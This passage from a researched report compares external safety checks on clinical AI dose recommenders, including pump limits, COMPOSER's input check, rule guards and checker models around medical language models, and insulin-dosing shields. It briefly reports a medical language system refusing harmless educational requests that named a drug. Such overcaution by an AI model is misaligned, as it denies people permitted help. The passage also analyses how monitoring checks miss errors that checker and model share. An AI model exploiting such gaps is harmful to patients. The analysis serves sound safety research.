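A constraint used during training does not protect patients if the finished policy violates it. Hospitals already use software that checks drug orders and infusion rates as staff enter them, and most of these checks would work just as well on doses from a treatment recommender.

| Control | What it takes in | What it compares | What happens on failure |
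|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose | Proposed dose and body weight | The dose with a ceiling for that drug | Software blocks the dose or replaces it with the ceiling |
| Limit on rate of change | Proposed and current doses | The difference with the largest permitted step | Software replaces the dose with a smaller change or refers it to a clinician |
| Allergy check | Proposed drug and recorded allergies | The drug and its chemical relatives with the allergy list | Software warns the prescriber, who can usually continue |
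| Interaction check | Proposed drug and current drugs | Each pair with a table of known interactions | Software warns the prescriber, who can usually continue |
| Soft pump limit | Drug, rate and weight entered at the pump | The dose with the usual range | The pump warns the nurse, who can confirm and continue |
| Hard pump limit | Drug, rate and weight entered at the pump | The dose with an absolute limit | The pump refuses to run until the nurse changes the dose |
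| Input check | The patient's readings | The readings with plausible values or with the training patients | Software withholds advice and leaves the decision to a clinician |

The allergy and interaction checks would add little protection to the AI Clinician, because it chooses only amounts of fluid and vasopressor. They matter more for a system that chooses between drugs.

None of the drug and dose checks uses blood pressure. A patient with a mean arterial pressure of 97 mmHg could therefore receive norepinephrine at 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute without any warning, although Festor and colleagues classed that dose as unsafe at that pressure. To catch it, a hospital would need a rule that considers both the dose and blood pressure, much as rule-based insulin checks consider both the dose and blood glucose.

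### What infusion-pump limits catch

A smart infusion pump has a drug library, which lists dose limits for each drug and ward. Nurses can override a soft limit by confirming the dose but cannot override a hard one, as the study protocol *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* explains.

*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,738 infusions from five units in Bogotá. Nurses used the drug library for 66 percent of them and ran the rest in a basic mode, in which the pump does not identify the drug and so cannot apply that drug's limits. Over the year, staff overrode soft limits 9,995 times, and hard limits blocked 5,589 entries.

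The hard limit for norepinephrine was 0.8, and staff tried to enter doses from 0.9 to 280. The entry of 280 was almost certainly a typing or unit error, but an entry of 0.9 could have been a deliberate choice for someone in severe shock, in which case the block delayed treatment. The count of blocked entries may therefore include some that were not errors. Midazolam, fentanyl and norepinephrine accounted for 76 percent of the hard-limit blocks on high-risk drugs. The researchers mistakenly presented this figure as the share of potential adverse events that the pumps had prevented.

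A pump limit of 0.8 would never block a dose recommended by the sepsis model that Jia and colleagues retrained, because the highest dose that model can recommend is 0.786. The limit would catch a nurse's error in typing 7.86 instead. It protects against mistakes in carrying out a recommendation, but does almost nothing about a bad recommendation.

Soft limits can prevent more mistakes than hard ones, even when staff override most warnings. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit. Hard limits stopped 160 attempts, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. Staff overrode 79 percent of soft alerts but changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after seeing one, about 13 times the number of hard stops.

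Estimates of the overall benefit vary widely with the method. In one study in the review *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, pumps averted 36,942 departures from preset limits in 124,229 infusion programmes, or about 30 for every 100. Husch and colleagues inspected infusions across a hospital for errors. According to the ECLIPSE protocol, they found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs, and judged that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors. A wrong rate often falls within the permitted range, where a limit cannot detect it.

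The pump also relies on what the nurse enters. If someone types a weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, the patient receives 2.2 times the intended dose while the screen shows the correct number. Sending orders directly from the electronic record to the pump prevents some of these errors. The review *Beyond Human Error* reports that such links cut administration errors by 15 to 55 percent, and warns that staff may bypass them if they are slower than manual entry. With a treatment recommender, the same link would send accepted recommendations to the pump without retyping, including wrong ones.

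Hospitals can test limits before using them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a test in which researchers turned error reports from a newborn unit into test cases, with rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high and mix-ups between drugs. They then ran 226 pump entries to see which triggered an alert. Developers could test a recommender's external controls the same way, by sending them deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many get through.

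### How a cap on dose changes can delay treatment

A limit on the rate of change targets the jumps in dose that Jia and colleagues counted. If *r*<sub>t</sub> is the recommended dose at step *t*, *d*<sub>t</sub> the dose the patient receives and δ the largest permitted change, then

$$d_t=d_{t-1}+\min\big(\delta,\ \max(-\delta,\ r_t-d_{t-1})\big)$$

Suppose δ is 0.3, the patient is on no vasopressor, and the model recommends 0.786 at three successive four-hour steps.

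| Time | Recommended dose | Dose after the cap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0.786 | 0.3 | 0.486 |
| 4 hours | 0.786 | 0.6 | 0.186 |
| 8 hours | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0 |

The patient reaches the full dose eight hours late and, during those hours, receives 57 percent of the drug the model recommended. The cap reduces the overdose and gives staff time to notice it if the recommendation was a mistake, but it causes undertreatment if the patient really was in severe shock.

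The cap limits decreases in dose as much as increases. When the model recommends stopping a dose of 0.786, the patient gets 0.486, then 0.186, and comes off the drug only after eight hours. This gradual reduction protects against a sudden collapse in blood pressure but prolongs treatment for someone whose pressure is already too high.

Most of the delay comes from tying the cap to the decision step. If the software could raise the dose by 0.3 every 15 minutes, the patient would reach 0.786 in half an hour, with a chance to check blood pressure after each rise. The software could also give 0.3 immediately and ask a clinician to approve the rest, but this works only if someone answers quickly.

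The cap must also compare each recommendation with the dose the patient is currently receiving. If it used the model's previous recommendation instead, it could allow a dose change above the limit whenever the doctor had not followed that recommendation.

One advantage of a cap is that it produces intermediate doses, such as 0.3 and 0.6, that the model's own menu lacks. But the model has not learned to plan around the cap, and the same is true of a list of forbidden doses applied only at the bedside.

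### Why prescribers override most drug alerts

Allergy and interaction checks usually end in a warning, which prescribers nearly always override. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023, and 98.5 percent of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that physicians at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts.

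Physicians may override an alert and still follow its advice. In Medina, their most common reasons for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27 percent). Physicians are also right to override many other alerts. Reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3 percent) clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often ignored.

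Prescribers can overlook a useful warning among many others. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients at two Saudi hospitals. Prescribers overrode 95 percent of the alerts, and the ones they most often overrode wrongly were for drug allergies.

More alerts would not necessarily catch every error. In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026), a hospital's rule-based system caught 67.6 percent of prescription errors, with many false alarms. An experienced pharmacist working from memory caught fewer than half. The same pharmacist compiled the reference list of errors using a searchable drug database, so neither figure would include errors missing from that database.

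Checks on a treatment recommender can avoid some of this burden. The software has to interrupt a doctor whose order fails a check, but it can withhold a model's failed recommendation before anyone reads it, or show the next-best dose that passes. The hospital should still log each failure, because filtering them silently could hide that the model is getting worse.

### How COMPOSER turns unfamiliar patients away

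A dose limit cannot help when the model recommends an ordinary dose for an unusual patient. An input check can, by withholding advice about patients who are too different from those in the training data. COMPOSER, a neural network developed at the University of California San Diego to predict sepsis, has such a check. It does not recommend treatment, but developers could put the same kind of check in front of a dose recommender.

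Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe three stages, which run every hour for each patient:

1. The software gives older readings less weight, and a small network condenses the record into 40 numbers.
2. A method called conformal prediction compares those numbers with two reference sets from the training data, one of hours with sepsis and one of hours without.
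3. If the patient fits either set, another network estimates the risk of sepsis. Otherwise COMPOSER gives no estimate and labels the hour "indeterminate".

For the comparison, the software gives each hour a score η, which is higher when the hour is less like the examples in a set. It then calculates how many of the *M* examples are at least as unusual as the new hour:

$$p=\frac{\#\{i:\eta_i\geq\eta_{\text{new}}\}}{M}$$

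The hour fits the set if *p* is above 0.05. In a hypothetical set of 200 examples, if six are as unusual as the new hour, *p* is 0.03 and the hour does not fit. The hour still gets an estimate if it fits the other set.

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on records from two health systems, where it made more than six million hourly predictions. It rejected about 20 percent of hours without sepsis and 8 percent of hours with it. The developers intended this difference and chose reference sets that favoured catching sepsis over avoiding false alarms. In a typical group of patients, only 1.1 percent of those with sepsis had every septic hour rejected.

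In intensive care at the second hospital, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. The ordinary network lacked both the input check and the weighting of older readings, so the input check may not account for the whole difference.

This check is external by the switch-off test, since removing it changes which risk estimates staff receive but not the estimates themselves. But it still depends on the model, because it compares patients using the 40 numbers that the model's network produces. If the network discards the detail that makes a patient unusual, the check cannot detect it.

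In the blog post *Making AI Algorithms Safer*, COMPOSER's developers compared the check to a circuit breaker, which cuts the power when the voltage is wrong, whereas a label only states the right voltage for an appliance. They also suggested tracking the rejection rate by week or month. A rise could reveal a change in patients or equipment long before the hospital had enough outcomes to measure accuracy.

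Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged that it was "not readily obvious" what staff should do with a rejected patient. If a dose recommender only gives advice, the doctor chooses a dose as usual after a rejection. A system that controlled the pump itself would need a default, such as keeping the current dose unchanged and calling a nurse.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis before and after two San Diego emergency departments began using COMPOSER. Nurses received its alerts and decided whether to tell a physician. After the change, 9.5 percent of patients died in hospital (11.4 percent expected), and staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53.4 percent (48.4 percent expected).

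The expected death rate came from a statistical forecast. The rate before the alerts was 10.3 percent, so more than half of the apparent 1.9-point improvement depends on the forecast that deaths would have risen without them. The study was not randomised, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites. It also tested the whole alert system and had no comparison group using COMPOSER without its input check.

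The nurses' responses are perhaps better evidence for having fewer alerts. Nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts each per month and closed only 5.9 percent without acknowledging them. They chose the response "Will Notify MD Immediately" more than half the time.

### Rules for the output of medical language models

A language model can recommend any drug at any dose, so its output needs checks that the AI Clinician's 25 fixed options do not need. According to *User Beware*, a case series on dosing in kidney disease, the same question can also produce meaningfully different doses, because these models predict text and do not calculate how the body clears a drug.

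Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, placed five sets of fixed rules around five language models. The rules cover an answer's format, its completeness, the limits of the model's authority, its use of software tools and its consistency. If an answer breaks a rule, the software prompts the model to repair the answer. If the repair fails, the system can withhold the answer and refer the case to a clinician.

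With referral, no more than 6 percent of the output that reached users broke a rule. Without it, the figure ranged from 0 to 50 percent depending on the model. Referral created much more work with some models than with others. Over 99 percent of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, passed the rules, compared with fewer than half of those from Qwen 7B, a small open model.

These percentages measure compliance with the rules, not whether the answers were medically sound. When an emergency physician reviewed 30 answers that had passed, 5 were potentially harmful, and 2 of those could have been catastrophic. The errors included a misread laboratory result and an inappropriate drug, which no rule covered. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true rate of potentially harmful answers could plausibly be from 7 to 34 percent.

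Rules about specific drugs can fill part of this gap. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical language system with a short table of dangerous combinations, such as ACE inhibitors (blood pressure drugs) in pregnancy. A short table is easy to inspect but covers few drugs. The system also refused harmless educational requests that mentioned a drug by name.

A rule can introduce its own errors. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested small language models that extract drugs and doses from prescriptions. A separate rule checked each number against the text within 50 characters of the drug's name. For one patient, the model correctly read atorvastatin once a day, but the rule found "twice a day" in the line for metformin and changed the answer. Across three versions of the system, the rule caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named drugs. Limiting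 the search to the drug's own line should prevent that mistake, though the test was small.

### When a second model checks the first

A second language model can judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each claim in the answers with the European guidelines and flagged contradictions for correction.

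The researchers examined all 606 flags by hand. Of these, 284 marked real errors, 235 were mistakes by the checker, and the rest came from differences between sources or editions of the guidelines. The process still helped, leaving real errors in 1.7 percent of final answers, but the correction step had introduced 35 percent of the remaining errors. One run caught 36 to 41 percent of the known errors, and three runs together caught 71 to 80 percent.

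A checker also has to use the patient's details. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 5,001 artificial cases in which a prescription is safe for one patient and unsafe for another. Before extra training, models judged the prescriptions about as accurately without the patient's profile as with it, so they were barely using it. After training, the best versions missed about 2 to 4 percent of unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 7 to 12 percent of safe ones.

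Those error rates look low partly because just over half of the test cases were unsafe. One version caught 96 percent of unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 7.2 percent of safe ones. In a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 prescriptions were unsafe, those rates would produce about 19 correct alerts and 71 false ones. Nearly four in five alerts would be wrong, and prescribers would have good reason to ignore them.

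A checker may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas choosing wrong answers at random would give 33 percent. Some of this difference is expected, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. However, the overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes without becoming better at catching each other's.

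Suppose a model and its checker each get 100 of 1,000 four-option dosing questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 questions and will give the same wrong answer on about 3, which will pass the check. If they tend to miss the same questions, both might be wrong on 50. At Kim and colleagues' 60% rate of agreement, 30 wrong answers would then pass, about ten times as many.

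A different kind of checker can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of a different type of automated judge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that looking for contradictions between answers also misses errors that are shared and consistent.

Giving the checker different information is a more promising approach. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to COMPOSER, which uses readings and laboratory results but not doctors' notes. When COMPOSER's risk score is uncertain, the language model extracts symptoms from the notes, and a separate calculation ranks the possible diagnoses. The system then raises an alarm only if severe sepsis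 is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

In 754 emergency visits in 2024, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 25 to 58 percent, and the system still detected 71 percent of sepsis cases. A vasopressor check could use notes in a similar way, for instance to identify patients who need unusually high blood pressure after a head injury.

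## Forecasting checks compared with trained-in constraints in insulin dosing

An external check can forecast how a patient will respond to a dose and reject the dose if the forecast looks dangerous, rather than comparing it with a fixed limit. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a check on policies trained under constraints to recommend insulin doses for simulated people with diabetes. The policies controlled glucose well in the patients they had trained on but less well in new ones. Adding the check recovered much of the lost performance for some policies and little for others.

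### Thirty virtual patients

The simulator is one of the UVA/Padova models, whose equations describe how food raises blood glucose and how insulin lowers it. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts a model from this family in place of animal tests of new insulin controllers. Kwon and colleagues used ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults, and simulated each with three forms of diabetes: type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. In type 1 the body makes no insulin, while in type 2 it makes some but responds to it weakly.

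The patients differ in their sensitivity to insulin and in how quickly they absorb food and clear insulin from the blood. These traits are not among the policy's 14 inputs, which include the glucose sensor's reading and trend, the insulin still active from recent doses, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. Every five minutes, the policy recommends a bolus (a single dose of fast-acting insulin) and an amount of carbohydrate to eat. Either can be zero.

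The simulator applies its own rules before the patient acts on this advice. For example, it rejects any bolus when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL and any bolus after the eighth in a day. The runs that Kwon and colleagues call unshielded therefore include some external controls.

For each age group and form of diabetes, the researchers trained a policy on patient 1 alone, in runs of one simulated day. They then tested it on patients 2 to 10 for seven days each.

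The constraint limited the total penalty for a day to 100. Glucose outside the range of 70 to 180 adds to the penalty, and low glucose adds more than high. Under the published formula, a steady reading of 60 adds about 0.53 at each step and a steady 230 adds 0.35. A day has 288 steps, so a patient who spent all of it at 230 would accumulate a penalty of about 101, just over the limit. A constraint this loose may not have restrained the better policies much, and a stricter one might have left more room for error with new patients.

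### How the constrained policies did on new patients

Kwon and colleagues measured time in range and a risk index, which weights each glucose reading by how dangerous it is. The index is zero at about 112 mg/dL, roughly 8 at either end of the target range (70 and 180), and 22 at either 50 or 250, so a reading 20 mg/dL below the range counts as much as one 70 mg/dL above it.

| Method | How it handles the limit | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
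|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Checks each update against the limit | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | Updates the policy, then moves it back within the limit | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | Solves the constrained problem with simpler calculations | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | Self-adjusting penalty | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
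| RCPO | Self-adjusting penalty | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | Self-adjusting penalty | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | Updates the policy, then moves it back within the limit | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

CPO's loss of 10.6 percentage points means about two and a half more hours a day outside the range. Kwon and colleagues gave a time in range above 80 percent and a risk index below 5 as examples of safe control. The average results for seven of the eight methods met both standards on their training patients but neither standard on the new patients.

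PCPO is the exception because it never learned to control glucose. Its small improvement on new patients is not evidence that it generalises well, and Kwon and colleagues attribute its results to failed training.

On new patients, the seven working methods were within four points of one another. Whether the patient was new mattered more than which of the seven methods was used. The researchers reported clinical measures but not the constrained cost, so the table does not show how far the policies exceeded the limit they had trained under.

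### From forecast to advice

The shield works on the probabilities that a policy gives to its possible actions. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the boluses that the policy considers likeliest and pairs each with every available amount of carbohydrate.
2. It forecasts glucose for each pair over the coming period. The researchers tested the forecasts up to two hours ahead, which matters because insulin acts slowly.
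3. It flags a pair if the lowest forecast value is below 80 mg/dL or the highest is above an upper alarm threshold, which is set somewhat below 180.
4. It adds a penalty *M* to the score of each flagged pair and recalculates the probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{M(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,e^{M(s,a')}}$$

Suppose a policy assigns a probability of 60 percent to two units of insulin, 30 percent to one unit and 10 percent to none, with no food in each case. The shield forecasts a lowest glucose level of 72 mg/dL after two units, 84 after one and 97 after none, so it flags only the two-unit dose. A penalty of −5, the mildest in the main experiments, multiplies that dose's probability by about 0.007. After rescaling the probabilities to total 100 percent, two units has a probability of 1 percent, one unit 74 percent and no insulin 25 percent. With the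 harshest penalty, −15, the probability of two units is about one in two million.

The shield therefore makes a flagged dose less likely but does not rule it out. If it flags every option equally, the penalties cancel out and the probabilities return to 60, 30 and 10.

The shield makes no forecast for doses outside the most likely group, so penalizing the doses it does check can make an unchecked dose more likely. Suppose the three doses above share 99 percent of the probability and an unchecked four-unit dose has the remaining 1 percent. If the shield flags all three with a penalty of −5, the four-unit dose's probability rises to 60 percent. Under the published rule, this could happen whenever glucose is above the upper alarm threshold, because every forecast then starts too high. A separate rule discourages large boluses, but only while glucose is between 70 and 180. Kwon and colleagues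 do not discuss this case, and their released code may handle it differently.

The forecasting check is also off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. Small errors in this range had made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending sugar, so the researchers left decisions to the policy. A patient at 75 and falling has no forecasting check, although the rule against large boluses still applies. Below 70 the simulator blocks insulin, and below 60 the shield recommends about 15 grams of carbohydrate regardless of the forecast. A real system would need an equivalent of the simulator's block to cover the gap.

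### A margin of 10 and forecasts that miss by 30

Kwon and colleagues proved a guarantee for doses that pass the check. They set the alarm at 80 mg/dL and the harm limit at 70, which leaves a margin for error, ε, of 10. If α is the chance that the forecast is too high by more than ε at any point in the period, then

$$\Pr\Big(\min_{\tau}\text{glucose}_\tau\geq70\Big)\geq1-\alpha$$

A dose passes only if its lowest forecast glucose is at least 80, so true glucose cannot fall below 70 as long as no forecast value is more than 10 too high. For example, a dose with a forecast low of 83 leads to a true low of at least 73. If that forecast is 15 too high, the true low could be 68, and the guarantee no longer applies.

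The result therefore depends on α, but Kwon and colleagues don't give its value. They chose a margin of about twice the forecaster's typical error, which was 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. The forecasts were much less accurate for unseen patients. The table shows the average size of the error in mg/dL.

| | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
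| Type 2 with a pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without a pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

In five of the nine groups, the average error is larger than the margin. Some of these errors are underestimates, which do not weaken protection against low glucose. But if the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 40 percent of forecasts for children with type 1 diabetes would be too high by more than 10 at any given moment. For adults with type 2 diabetes who use a pump, the group with the most accurate forecasts, the figure would be about 16 percent. The guaranteed chance of staying above 70 would then be at most 60 percent for children with type 1 diabetes. Their actual chance would usually be higher, because many permitted doses have forecasts well above 80.

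So the forecaster also performs worse under distribution shift, but unlike the policies, it can adapt. It combines several standard glucose curves, and for each new patient it finds the mixture that best fits the patient's recent glucose readings. If one curve falls by 40 after a dose, another falls by 10 and the patient's glucose fell by 25, an equal mixture fits. This adaptation needs no retraining, but it reduced the average error by only 1 to 10 percent compared with a fixed mixture. For children with type 1 diabetes, the error fell from 31.1 to 30.0.

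### Gains from the shield

The shield improved control in most cases despite these errors. A forecast can have a large absolute error and still correctly rank two units as riskier than one. The table gives the percentage-point change in time in range for new patients.

| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 with a pump | Type 2 without a pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
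| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Average | +4.5 | +7.8 | +4.4 |

Kwon and colleagues highlight gains of 13 to 14 points for CPO and PPO-Lag, but these apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump, where the two methods reached about 95 and 93 percent. PPO-Lag's gain there amounts to more than three hours a day. For type 1 diabetes, they cite an average gain of 6.08 points, which is close to the average for the six methods that improved. The average across all eight methods is 4.5 points.

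Some entries are less certain than they look. The researchers ran each experiment from three random starting points, and the results for shielded RCPO in type 2 diabetes with a pump varied by about 10 points around the average. For CRPO without a pump, they report exactly zero variation on every measure. Three separate runs are unlikely to match that closely, so the gain of 11.8 points may come from a single run.

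Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shield helped most in type 2 diabetes with a pump because those patients differ most from the training patient. The unshielded results provide little support for this explanation, since CPO and PPO-Lag did slightly better in those patients than in patients with type 1 diabetes. More accurate forecasts may partly explain the larger benefit, but forecasts were about as accurate for patients without a pump, who benefited less.

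Glucose sometimes became more variable. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) rose by 4 to 5 percentage points under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues attribute the rise to rescue carbohydrates, which push glucose up sharply. That is plausible, because low-glucose events became less common under all three methods. However, time in range rose by less than one percentage point under RCPO and TRPO-Lag.

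In the main experiments, patients followed all the advice that the simulator's rules allowed. In a separate test, the shield raised CPO's time in range by 3.5 points when patients followed all of this advice, 4.2 when they followed three quarters and 3.6 when they followed half, averaged over the three forms of diabetes. The shield's benefit therefore did not depend on full compliance, but CPO's gain with full compliance was less than half the average gain in the main results. The researchers had also picked the penalty that gave the best time in range in this test, which favours the shield.

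The seven working policies triggered the shield at 28 to 34 percent of decisions, or roughly 80 to 100 times a day, so it acts more like a second controller than an emergency backup. The shield also added a lot of computing time. One set of CPO runs took 346 seconds with the shield and 11 without it. The extra time is unlikely to matter because decisions are five minutes apart.

### Why fixed rules produced fewer lows and worse control

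Kwon and colleagues also tried a shield with fixed rules, modelled on safety features in commercial pumps. It forces a rescue meal and blocks insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. It also blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 and falling, and pushes the policy to give insulin when glucose is above 250 and little insulin is still active. The following results for two methods in type 1 diabetes come from a more detailed analysis, whose figures differ slightly from those above.

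| Method and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, forecasts | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag, forecasts | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

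Across the eight methods and three forms of diabetes, the fixed rules left fewer low-glucose events than the forecasting shield in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also led to many more high-glucose events, which usually made the risk index worse than with no shield. A developer whose main concern is severe lows could reasonably prefer the fixed rules, at least until the forecasts improve.

Blocked insulin and forced meals fit the figures better than one explanation Kwon and colleagues offer, that large corrections for high glucose overshoot and cause a low, which triggers a rescue meal that raises glucose again. If that cycle were the main problem, lows should have become more common, but they fell sharply. Other rules or settings might have done less harm. Angehrn and colleagues described a real pump with automatic suspension that reduced low readings without making high ones more frequent.

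The forecasting shield also includes fixed rules, namely the rescue rule and the restriction on large boluses. Kwon and colleagues did not test the shield without the forecasts, so some of its advantage may come from better fixed rules.

The forecasting shield does little to improve a poor policy, because it mostly chooses among doses that the policy already favours. With PCPO in type 2 diabetes without a pump, time in range was 43 percent unshielded, 45 percent with forecasts and 47 percent with fixed rules, which can force an action the policy would rarely choose. None of these results is acceptable glucose control. Kwon and colleagues say fixed rules can also do better with CUP, but in their detailed results CUP had a higher time in range with forecasts than with fixed rules in all three forms of diabetes.

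### Whether one training patient is a fair test

Kwon and colleagues concluded on their conference slides that "Safe RL needs test-time safety checks." Their experiment supports this for policies trained on a single patient. That is an unusually hard test for an internal control, because a policy trained at only one level of insulin sensitivity has had no chance to learn how to handle others. The researchers used one patient to imitate a shortage of patient data, but the simulator offers ten in each age group. Training on five and testing on the other five would have shown how much of the loss came from lack of variety in the training data.

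Some training methods are designed specifically for changed conditions, but none of the eight in this study are. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia and colleagues (2025) make a policy robust in a controlled environment, then transfer it to one that behaves differently. They prove that this is safe under what they call mild assumptions. Domain randomisation, a common alternative, varies the simulator during training. This variation may not be enough, since *SPiDR*, by As, Qu and colleagues, describes ordinary domain randomisation as prone to unsafe behaviour and proposes a more pessimistic version. The guardian that Yan and colleagues built for sepsis also acts during training, but it does not learn how a particular new patient responds.

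The shield in the diabetes study learns how sensitive a patient is to insulin, because its forecaster uses the patient's recent history. The policies receive mainly the present state. If developers gave a policy the same history, it might detect that a patient is unusually sensitive to insulin and lower the dose, which would be an internal control. The controls in the experiment therefore differ in how much they can learn about the patient, as well as in whether they are external or internal.

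The training patients may also have been easier to treat. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy for each of 30 virtual patients from the library that Kwon and colleagues adapted. Each policy was tested only on its own patient, yet the three patients numbered 1 averaged 92.1 percent of time in range, compared with 85.7 percent for the other 27. This 6.4-point gap is more than half the loss that Kwon and colleagues found for most methods.

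This evidence is only suggestive, because Kwon and colleagues altered the patients' physiology, and Zhao and colleagues had used adolescent 1 to develop their method, which may have favoured that patient. To settle this, researchers would need to train a policy on each of patients 2 to 10 and compare it with the policy transferred from patient 1.

The shield's gains do not have this problem, because they were measured on the same new patients with and without the shield. But Kwon and colleagues report no shielded results for the training patients. If the shield helped those patients just as much, it would be a good addition to any policy but would not close the gap between training patients and new ones. Every policy was also trained under a constraint, so the study cannot show whether a shield makes constraints unnecessary. No reply to the study or independent replication seems to have appeared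 by December 2026.

### Other insulin controllers that combine the two

Recent studies of insulin dosing tend to put internal and external controls into one system and compare the whole with older controllers. Zhao and colleagues, for example, halved the reward when glucose was outside the range of 70 to 180 and set it to zero below 50. They also placed an adjuster outside the model, which stops insulin below 80 mg/dL and otherwise multiplies the dose by

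$$\frac{G_t}{112.5}\times\Big(\frac{G_t}{G_{t-1}}\Big)^2$$

where *G*<sub>t</sub> is the latest reading and *G*<sub>t−1</sub> the one before. A further factor reduces doses at night. If glucose is 100 and was 105 at the last reading, the patient receives 81 percent of the recommended dose. If it has risen from 240 to 250 during the day, the patient receives 2.4 times the dose. A safety control that can more than double an insulin dose needs a limit of its own.

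The typical virtual patient spent 87 percent of the time in range and under 1 percent below it. Zhao and colleagues did not test the reward and the adjuster separately, so either could account for most of this result. They also noted that trained policies often work only for specific patients. Training a new policy took over 4,000 simulated days, which would be more than a decade of real treatment.

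*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses a forecasting check that looks 30 minutes ahead. Unlike the fixed margin of 10, its safety margin is based on the measured size of past forecast errors. When a dose fails, the software searches for the largest lower dose that passes, and gives no dose if it finds none. This solves the problem of what to give instead, at least for insulin. However, the check uses the forecast's weighted average and overall slope, not its lowest point, so it could miss a brief dip.

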